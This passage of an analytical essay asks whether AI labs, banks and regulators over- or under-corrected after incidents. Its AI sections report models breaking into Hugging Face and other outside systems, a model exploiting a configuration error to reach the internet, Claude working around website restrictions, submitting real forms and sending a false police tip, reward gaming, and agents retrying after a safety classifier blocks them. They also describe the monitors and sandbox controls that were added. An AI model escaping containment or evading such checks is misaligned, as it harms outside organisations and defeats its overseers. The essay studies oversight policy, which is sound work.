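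A ratchet, where rules tighten but never loosen, would lead to too much restriction rather than a swing between too much and too little. Good evidence suggests that repeal is rare. American federal agencies add thousands of rules a year and seldom remove old ones, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation*. Adam, Hurka and colleagues note in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* that rules have piled up even in social policy, where governments have been under constant pressure to cut.

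Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* reports that American agencies rarely reversed their readings of ambiguous laws after a federal appeals court had upheld them. Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack followed 96 such decisions between 2004 and 2024 to test the accusation, made by courts and commentators, that agencies change their minds with every election. The agencies later reversed only three of those readings across four presidential administrations, though they often amended the rules in smaller ways.

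This is strong evidence against frequent swings in formal regulations that courts have upheld. But an agency has little reason to redo such a regulation, because the process is expensive. A president can revoke an executive order much more easily, and a laboratory can easily change its own policy. Restrictions of that kind may swing much more than the 96 readings did.

The growth of rules doesn't show that disasters cause it either. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023) lists its main drivers as public demands, competition between parties, fragmented institutions and the workings of bureaucracy, all of which operate in ordinary years. It is also disputed whether crises explain the growth of government spending. Econlib's *Government Growth* describes a ratchet after the two world wars, when governments reversed much but not all of their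 wartime expansion. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. In Bet On It's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Sweden stayed out of both wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy.

Rules can also weaken while they remain on the books. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* accepts Hanson's logic but disputes his facts, because industries lobby for exceptions, some administrations enforce the law less than others, and new technology escapes old rules. A later post, *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited*, adds the example of the repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 US law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. It argues that the long period without a major depression helped cause the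 repeal.

New technology can also make an old rule stricter. In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Frazier gives the example of a rule that truck drivers must put out warning triangles when they park. Drivers could follow it easily, but it obstructs driverless trucks, which have nobody on board to put the triangles out. A count of laws is therefore a poor measure of restriction, because it misses this kind of change and can rise even while enforcement lapses.

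### Telling the explanations apart

Four questions can help to separate these explanations in a real record. The table shows the answers each would lead one to expect.

| Question | Forgotten pending changes | Gradual loosening, sudden tightening | Sound response to evidence | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the change larger than the evidence supported? | Yes, once the repeated corrections are added up | Not necessarily, as it may only restore the old level | No | Often |
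| Did a second change come before the first could show its effect? | Yes, and about as large as if the first had not happened | Not usually | Only if it allowed for the first or followed new evidence | Often, while public attention lasts |
| Did the reversal overshoot too? | Yes | The loosening goes too far, but the tightening doesn't | No | Possibly, when attention fades or power changes hands |
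| Did a new outside event explain the change? | No | An incident explains the tightening, but nothing explains the loosening | Yes, an event that revealed something about the risk | Yes, such as an election, a hearing or a lawsuit |

To judge the size of a change, an investigator has to reconstruct what the overseer knew and what consequences mistakes would have had for her. Evidence usually supports a range of responses, as the estimates of 1.33 and 1.83 illustrate. A change is clearly too large only if no combination of a reasonable earlier belief and a reasonable view of those consequences would justify it.

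An overseer who takes every pending restriction into account may still tighten in several steps, each smaller than the last. A second restriction added before the first has taken effect is therefore not enough to show that the overseer forgot the first. Organisations also announce a single plan in stages, so the investigator needs the dates of both the decisions and the announcements.

Reversals are the most informative part of the record, but also the easiest to misread. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that changing AI rules as understanding improves is crucial to good regulation. A reversal overshoots only if it goes beyond what the evidence supported at the time. An incident after rules are loosened doesn't prove that the loosening went too far, because even sensible rules leave some risk.

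An incident often brings new evidence and public anger together, so it can be hard to tell which one led an overseer to tighten restrictions. The two are easier to separate when the overseer learned of a serious fault before the public did. If she tightened at once, publicity can't have been the reason, but if she waited until a newspaper reported the fault, evidence alone can't explain the timing.

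Grigorev's account covers only part of what the test requires. The deletion was new evidence about his agent, and losing the platform for good would have been far worse for him than spending time reading plans, as he now does, so a strict rule was easy to justify. He added the other protections at about the same time, before any of them could show an effect, but there is no sign that he had forgotten one when he chose the next. He had not yet loosened anything when he wrote his account, so the question about reversals can't be answered.

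## What AI companies and their customers did after incidents

Two AI laboratories, several American banks and OpenAI have left longer records than Grigorev's, and some include the reversal missing from his. The table outlines five sequences.

| Overseer | Incident or warning | When it came to light | First restriction | Relaxation | Further tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training | Models broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Halted risky runs at once, then paused some training for two weeks | Restarted part of the work by 18 August | Paused again in September, resumed on 1 October without internet access |
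| OpenAI, releasing Astra | Signs of dangerous hacking ability | August 2026 | Slowed development | Released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September |
| Anthropic, testing | Models broke into outside systems, from January 2026 | July and August 2026 | Stopped all hacking tests on 23 July | Restarted them by 31 August | Suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations in October |
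| US banks | The Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | Limited their own agents, as reported in November | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | A teenager's suicide in April 2025 | Lawsuit in August 2025 | Made ChatGPT more cautious about mental health | Announced on 14 October 2025 | None for most adults |

### OpenAI's two training pauses

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI halted every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the halted work item by item to decide what could restart. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for two weeks the company also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards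 for completing tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported.

The work that resumed faced heavier restrictions. OpenAI now isolates model-written code more strictly and monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

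In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "building an offline world".

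Training stopped and restarted twice in under three months, each time with more safeguards in place than before. Because the restrictions were never loosened, these stops and starts were not a swing between too much and too little restriction.

The timing of the second tightening looks more suspicious. OpenAI was still installing its first set of controls in mid-August, and by October it had added a much stricter one. The forgetful overseer in the earlier illustration also kept ordering new restrictions before the old ones had taken effect. But OpenAI was responding to a new incident, and it did not just order more of the same. If OpenAI had already moved the model's work to the August controls when the incident happened, those controls had failed. Otherwise, the August plan was unfinished and might have been enough.

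It is easier to argue that the August restrictions were too weak than that the October ones were too strong. By the end of August, Anthropic was already asking its outside testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default and to check the connection before every test. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for training a month later. But training covers a much wider range of tasks than hacking tests, so working offline probably hinders it more. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure, so outsiders can't weigh that cost against the risk.

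### Shelving one model and releasing the next

OpenAI also restricted a model that had not been involved in any break-in. In early August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, then in development, might have hacking ability that counts as critical under its Preparedness Framework. The framework is the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, first published in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

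This restriction is easier to defend because it applied a threshold from a rule written three years earlier, not one invented in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was under most pressure to look careful. The company still had to judge whether preliminary evidence was enough to apply the threshold, and the break-in may have influenced that judgement.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

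A company would do this if the first version failed a fixed standard and the second passed, or if the company lowered its standard because the delay was driving customers away. Comparing both versions on the same tests, with a pass mark set before either was tested, would distinguish the two cases. On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documents could settle which case applies if they recorded the pass mark and the date the company chose it.

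The release was only a limited relaxation, because OpenAI had held back a different model. Whether the release went too far will depend on how GPT-6.2 Astra behaves in use, and a few weeks is too short to learn much about rare harm.

### Anthropic's tests and live internet access

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records. The broad stop was reasonable because Anthropic did not yet know how many break-ins there had been, and a few weeks of delayed testing would do little harm compared with another break-in. It later found four, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner. With hindsight, Anthropic could have stopped only that partner's tests.

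Anthropic paused its internal tests only briefly, and its outside testers had also restarted by 31 August. The outside testers had to meet new conditions, such as stating in every prompt which systems the model may access. Tests that needed the internet were still possible in some cases, if Anthropic and the tester could reliably detect and stop a model that went beyond its task.

Fear of publicity may have played some part in Anthropic's July stop, because the company knew that OpenAI's break-in was in the news and that it would soon have to tell the organisations its own models had entered. Public anger over Anthropic's own break-ins can't explain the stop, because the company only made them public a week later.

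In October Anthropic tightened restrictions again, cutting live web access for internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. By early December there was no public sign that Anthropic had lifted the suspension.

Of the decisions in these five sequences, this one comes closest to the error in the beer game, because some of the evidence behind it was old. Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, before Anthropic had tightened anything, so an overseer would be wrong to treat the tip as proof that the August safeguards had failed.

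But those safeguards would not have closed this gap anyway. Anthropic's real-time filter screened for escapes from test environments, not for misbehaviour on ordinary web pages. The company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, but that monitoring reviews records afterwards, so it can't stop an agent from submitting a form. The October suspension was therefore a first correction to a newly discovered problem, even though it was the second time in three months that Anthropic had tightened restrictions.

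The breadth of the suspension is harder to defend. Anthropic described the effects of these actions as minimal, yet it cut off live internet access for every internal evaluation. In July it had written that developers need to weigh the realism of internet access in tests against the risk. A test on simulated websites may not reveal how a model treats real ones, which is where Claude had just surprised its developers. If the suspension lasts, the hot stove effect could keep Anthropic from learning whether newer models behave better on real websites. The suspension seems sensible as a stopgap, but making it permanent would need a better reason than the harm reported so far.

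Anthropic has set conditions for ending other emergency measures. In early April, before it knew of any break-in, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and Anthropic reported that most had done so by early summer. In February, it had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. Neither step followed a public incident, so the company sometimes tightens controls without one.

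### Looser prompts, tighter tests

An AI laboratory has several levels of restriction at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats research, internal use and release to customers as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic tightened one level of restriction and loosened another in the same months.

On 14 August, when Anthropic had only partly restarted its riskiest training exercises, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, the classifier replaces the user's approval. On 22 October, less than two weeks after Southern's report on the suspension of live access, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

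How much this loosened restrictions depends on the user. Auto mode removed a check for people who used to read every prompt, but added one for people who had written a rule letting the agent run any Python program, because it sets aside rules that broad. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands because users had chosen their own mode, another AI model graded the harm, and the percentages don't measure how often each kind of session was flagged.

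The two decisions are compatible because they concern different dangers. The break-ins involved models that Anthropic was deliberately running without their usual safeguards against hacking, while Claude Code customers use released models with those safeguards. But the commercial incentives also differ. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although the keenest teams may have adopted it first. It earns nothing directly by letting its test models browse real websites. A company under pressure to look careful and sell more would tighten restrictions on test models and loosen them for Claude Code, but a company following the evidence might do the same.

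The October report's finding that Claude found ways around obstacles is relevant to auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task, so the classifier has to judge the second and third attempts as well as the first. Anthropic limits the danger by returning the user to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

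Users in the sawtooth account loosen restrictions out of habit, whereas Anthropic measured the habit, published its evidence and changed the default openly. It also started with individuals and smaller teams, and gave the administrators of large organisations more time. That is a better way to relax a restriction than leaving users to loosen it out of habit. Still, Anthropic planned to extend the default to those organisations within about a month. That is long enough to learn whether auto mode annoys people, but probably too short to learn whether it lets through a rare disaster, since laboratories had been taking two months or more to discover some of their own incidents.

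### Banks that reacted to another company's accident

By November, the Hugging Face break-in had led some banks to tighten controls on AI agents that were not involved in it. BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed banking and industry sources, said several large and mid-sized banks were separating their own agents from critical systems, blocking the agents' access to passwords and records, and limiting how long an agent could keep working. The banks were also planning how to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. They had already barred outside agents from making transactions in customers' accounts.

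The models that broke into Hugging Face were experimental ones under test, so they are a poor guide to how an agent that handles a bank's internal paperwork will behave. The banks might resemble the homeowners in Gallagher's study who bought flood insurance because they had seen someone else's flood on television. But several banks set up teams after the break-in to examine their own systems. If such a team found an agent with credentials it did not need, the bank had evidence from its own systems and good reason to act on it.

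Much of what the banks did also looks like catching up. They are bringing agents into the existing programmes that control who can log in to which systems, and keeping test systems separate from the ones that run daily business. These steps would have been sensible before July, so a large correction may have been overdue.

One source's account of a "chilling effect" on the adoption of the newest models is more worrying, because newer models did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated tests. This suggests that a bank that keeps an older model for safety could be choosing the riskier one, although the comparison covers only one laboratory's models in one kind of test.

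The banks' case doesn't answer the second question, whether later changes came before the effects of earlier ones could be seen. Reuters gave no dates for the separate measures, and a bank may have planned all of them together. The question about reversals also remains open, because no bank is known to have relaxed anything since. Banks also have to reassure customers and supervisors, which would lead them to adopt the same controls whether or not their internal teams found a fault.

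### ChatGPT and mental health

The clearest case of a company relaxing its limits is from 2025. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. On 14 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and that new tools would let the company safely relax the restrictions in most cases. The next day he added that OpenAI was not loosening its mental health policies and that teenagers would stay under stricter rules.

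Altman came close to admitting that the limits had been too strict for most users, but that does not make them an overcorrection. A company that can't tell which users are at risk may be right to restrict everyone, then relax the limits for the others once it can identify those at risk. Later that month OpenAI reported that its updated model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations of this kind. OpenAI wrote the standard and did the grading itself, but this is at least the kind of evidence that would justify relaxing the limits.

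The timing gives more cause for doubt. The lawsuit came four months after the death, and Altman's announcement came seven weeks after the lawsuit. OpenAI could measure its model's answers within days, but it could not yet have known how the stricter limits had affected the number of people harmed. Adults who found ChatGPT tiresome complained at once, which made the company more likely to relax the limits too early.

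It is unknown whether OpenAI relaxed its restrictions too early. Finding out would require comparing the rate of serious harm before, during and after the restrictions, while accounting for changes in the model and the number of users. Lawsuits can't be used to measure that rate because they are filed months after the harm and cover only the families who sue.

### Limits of the company evidence

These five sequences amount to fewer than five independent cases. Three of them involve the same company. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic's review and the banks' internal inquiries, so a single event set off much of the tightening. The banks are an unnamed group, and companies that changed nothing after the summer aren't included.

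The histories are also too short to rule out swings. The forgetful overseer in the earlier illustration decided on her first cut in month 5, and it took effect in month 8. Early December was only about four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, so a laboratory following exactly the same pattern would have shown only tightening by then.

Companies also choose what to disclose and when. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so dating the end of the pause by the announcement makes it look three weeks longer than it was. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using,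 but they had not verified the fixes.

Selective disclosure probably hides loosening more than tightening. A company that has just had an accident wants people to know about its new safeguards. It has little reason to announce that engineers have since regained an exemption, or that reviewers have begun to dismiss the filter's warnings without checking them. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that both laboratories were pausing or slowing some work but that "neither is stopping". Restrictions on the work that continued could have loosened without anyone outside the laboratories noticing.

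Even complete disclosure would leave the first of the four questions mostly unanswered, because there is no agreed way to measure the right amount of restriction. OpenAI has published how much computing power its monitoring uses, and Anthropic has published how much auto mode adds to its customers' output. Neither has estimated how much harm its restrictions prevent in terms that can be compared with those figures. No one can yet say how much Anthropic loses by testing its models offline, or how much harm a year of online testing would do to everyone else.

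## What governments and regulators did

Harm is easier to count for robotaxis than for hacking tests, because robotaxi operators record both crashes and miles driven. That makes it easier to judge whether an overseer restricted the cars too much. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took its cars off American freeways, put them back and took them off again.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Most of the dates up to July come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo described its decisions to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

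| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo or a regulator did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day until it could fix the causes |
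| June and July | No entries listed | Waymo updated its software from 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and reopened rides to the public in Phoenix on 29 July |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight entries into closed freeway lanes | Waymo updated its software again on 6 November |
| Early November | Three more cars entered a closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every other city |

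The April restriction did not prevent the entries in May, either because Waymo had already lifted it or because it did not cover the Bay Area. In April the cars missed signs at the ramps, whereas in May they were already on the freeway and moved from an open lane into a closed one. According to the recall report, the cars entered because their software failed to recognise the roadworks or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) said he "felt utterly helpless" as his car drove through the cones and sped away from the police.

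Waymo told SFist that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have done so about 380,000 times between 11 April and 18 May, so the 13 entries amount to roughly one in 29,000. The company's figure probably includes ordinary streets, which would make the rate on freeways higher. But the 13 entries happened on only three dates and may reflect a few badly handled closures, so counting them as independent failures could exaggerate the danger, as counting Fukushima's reactors separately did.

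The software update in June did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least 11 times in about six weeks in the autumn, not far below the rate in spring. The fleet had grown in the meantime. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, and Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it recalled 4,488 in November. Without a count of freeway miles, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update made the cars safer per mile.

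### Whether California acted too soon

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its ban five days after Waymo's second software update. Whether the DMV waited to see if that update worked depends on when the three cars drove into the closure near Burlingame, and accounts differ. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the event to 5 November, the day before the update. The recall notice quoted in Wilkins's (2026) *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* puts it a few days after the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the notice better.

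According to the recall notice, the latest fix had already failed at least once when the DMV tightened restrictions. Potter's account implies that no one could yet know whether the fix worked. The notice is the better evidence because it is based on what Waymo told the federal regulator.

The DMV's spokesman told KQED that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of 18 May. By November those corrections had been in place for more than four months, long enough for their effect to show.

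The DMV also had reason to doubt that a software update proved the cars were safe. In November NHTSA began examining whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

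It is harder to say whether the ban was too broad. Waymo's safety record is very good on average. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's September claim that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, or 841 fewer crashes. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

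If those averages held on freeways, a ban that moved passengers into cars with human drivers would cause injuries. However, Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only about six months before the first pause, so most of the miles were probably driven on ordinary streets. The averages are also weak evidence of the danger to a road crew working behind cones. Nobody was hurt in the freeway closures, but a driver who enters one at speed could kill several people.

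The evidence was sufficient for a freeway ban that left Waymo's street service running and that the DMV will lift once the company shows it has fixed the problem. The events in Phoenix count against a narrower ban covering only freeways with planned roadworks, because the roadworks there were planned and the cars drove in anyway.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It may have wanted to reassure other regulators, but it had better reason for caution than the banks that reacted to the Hugging Face break-in. Its cars use much the same software in every city, so a fault found in one city is evidence about the others.

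Public anger could also have influenced the DMV. A video of the Waymo trying to pass the police circulated widely before the ban became public. But the DMV imposed the ban on 11 November and it became public only on 17 November. An agency that mainly wanted to be seen acting would probably have announced it sooner. California had also strengthened its powers before any of the Bay Area incidents. On 28 April, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that both tightened oversight of driverless vehicles and allowed driverless lorries in the state.

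The weakest decision in the sequence is probably Waymo's return to the freeway in the summer, although the company was careful about it. It waited about a month after returning the first cars before it reopened rides to the public. It then started with one city, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) described a list of approved riders. The first entries listed after the restart date from October, more than three months after the first cars returned, so even a trial twice as long might have missed the fault. Waymo lifted its restriction because it believed it had repaired the software, so neither forgotten changes nor a run of quiet months alone explains the decision.

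### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Regulators can reverse a restriction quickly without admitting a mistake. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and some of their payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority cited the leak and also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

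In April the authority listed the changes OpenAI had to make. The company published more information about its use of personal data, gave Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the block.

Most of the authority's objections concerned how OpenAI had always worked, not the leak, which the company had already repaired. The authority could enforce those objections only if OpenAI had a reason to comply, so a complete block was less excessive than it looks. The authority reversed the block after changes that it could check immediately, so delay played almost no part. It did not become lenient afterwards, and in January 2025 it issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek.

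### American federal policy

Elections explain the largest reversal in American federal AI policy better than any incident does. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order aimed at removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

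The 2023 order had lasted less than 15 months, too short a time to show whether such reports prevent rare harm. Trump's party had promised the repeal six months beforehand, and no new evidence about the reports prompted it. Like the two parties in the earlier example, the two administrations disagreed about how much restriction was justified. Someone looking only at the dates could miss this and conclude that the government had reversed itself before the first change took effect.

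The reversal was also smaller in practice than on paper. The government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models from the leading laboratories, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the laboratories kept their own safety policies. But Trump continued to push for fewer restrictions, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

His statements became less consistent in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation",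 according to Bloomberg.

Those statements changed direction more than once in under ten weeks, but they didn't restrict anything. A task force may eventually recommend rules, but announcing one imposes no limits. The change of tone may have been a response to the summer's break-ins, to the September appeals from the heads of leading AI companies for a slower pace, or both. The dates don't show which, but they do suggest that anyone who measures policy by speeches will find swings that never affected the companies being regulated.

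### Postponement in the European Union

The European Union relaxed part of its AI Act before that part took effect. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and national governments approved it in May. Its bans on certain uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, applied from February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, followed in August 2025.

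The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The postponement gives companies 16 more months for the first group, until December 2027, and 12 more for the second, until August 2028. The Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models remain in force.

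In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, lobbied for a two-year pause. The Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply. Lobbying and late standards probably both contributed. Late standards alone could justify a delay, because companies can't be expected to meet requirements nobody has spelled out, but they don't explain why the executives also asked to pause the rules for general-purpose models.

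Lawmakers postponed rules that had not yet taken effect, so they must have had those rules in mind, unlike a player in the beer game who forgets what is on order. The postponement could not have been a response to how well the high-risk duties worked, because no company had yet had to follow them. Businesses could already estimate what compliance would cost, while the people the rules were meant to protect had no visible benefit to defend. That imbalance favours postponement even if officials remember all the pending rules.

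Europe would have to tighten again after the postponement for its policy to count as a swing. The rules for agents that Gardhouse and colleagues want would not necessarily qualify. A rule about how much freedom an agent may have, for example, would fill a gap that existed under the original timetable, though critics may call it a reversal if lawmakers adopt it before December 2027.

### A longer record from virus research

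AI policy is too new to have changed direction many times, but American policy on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study them, has done so several times since 2012. In both fields, the feared accident is rare and could be catastrophic.

In January 2012, after two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, leading flu scientists voluntarily agreed to the first pause on such work. They planned for it to last 60 days but did not resume the work until a year later.

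The US government intervened after a series of laboratory accidents in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revealed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health. On 17 October the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions.

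None of those accidents happened in a gain-of-function experiment, so the government was partly reacting to accidents in other kinds of work. They were still relevant, because if staff at the country's best-known laboratories could lose track of smallpox, an enhanced virus was more likely to escape from a good laboratory than many people had assumed.

The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, and the government began reviewing risky proposals individually before funding them. Critics objected that the reviewers saw only a handful of projects over the next several years. In May 2024, after a pandemic that some officials believed had begun with a laboratory leak, the Biden administration issued a broader policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was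 ready, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

Trump issued the 2025 order the day before the 2024 policy would have taken effect, so he added a correction before the last one had begun to work. The people who wrote the order did this knowingly. It named the 2024 policy, which they thought too weak, and called for its revision or replacement. A change of government explains the timing, as it does for his revocation of the AI order in January, although in this case he made the rules stricter.

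The relaxation in 2017 does not fit the forgetful overseer either. Suppose the paused experiments would have caused one escape every 100 years on average. Three years without the pause would then have had a 97 per cent chance of passing without an escape, so officials could see no improvement from the pause. A forgetful overseer would have kept adding restrictions. The government instead held public meetings, commissioned a study of risks and benefits, and replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

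Restrictions rose in 2014 after accidents, fell in 2017 after a planned review, and rose again in 2025 after a pandemic and an election. Scientists still disagree about how much the experiments help to prepare for pandemics, so it is also disputed whether the restrictions were ever excessive. Neither this record nor the shorter ones from AI policy shows that officials alternated between tightening and loosening because they forgot earlier changes whose effects had not yet appeared.

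The virus record shows that a restriction meant to prevent rare harm can last through several governments without producing evidence that would settle whether it works. Each new administration then has to rely on its own judgement, and may reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

### Overcorrection or underreaction

In June 2026 Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan the year before, warned that AI policy was overcorrecting. The public record shows no oscillation, but that does not refute him, because a government can overcorrect once without swinging back. His claim does require restrictions that went further than the evidence supported, however, and the federal government had placed few binding restrictions on AI models.

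California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. These requirements took effect in January 2026, less than six months before Ball gave his warning. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems in January and April, but the company had not yet noticed. Companies can't report incidents they haven't found, so neither supporters nor opponents of the law could have known in June how well it worked.

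OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the following month, which strengthened the complaint that AI was restricted too little. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments and outside tests, and for a government power to block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

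Sacks objects to Amodei's motives, but a company can benefit from a rule that is also justified. The break-ins, some of which took laboratories months to find, make a stronger case that the federal government underreacted than that it overreacted. A proposed rule could still be too strict, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic had already tightened their own restrictions by the time Amodei published his plan. A regulator who ignored those changes would repeat the error of the two overseers in the earlier illustration, who each tried to close the same gap.

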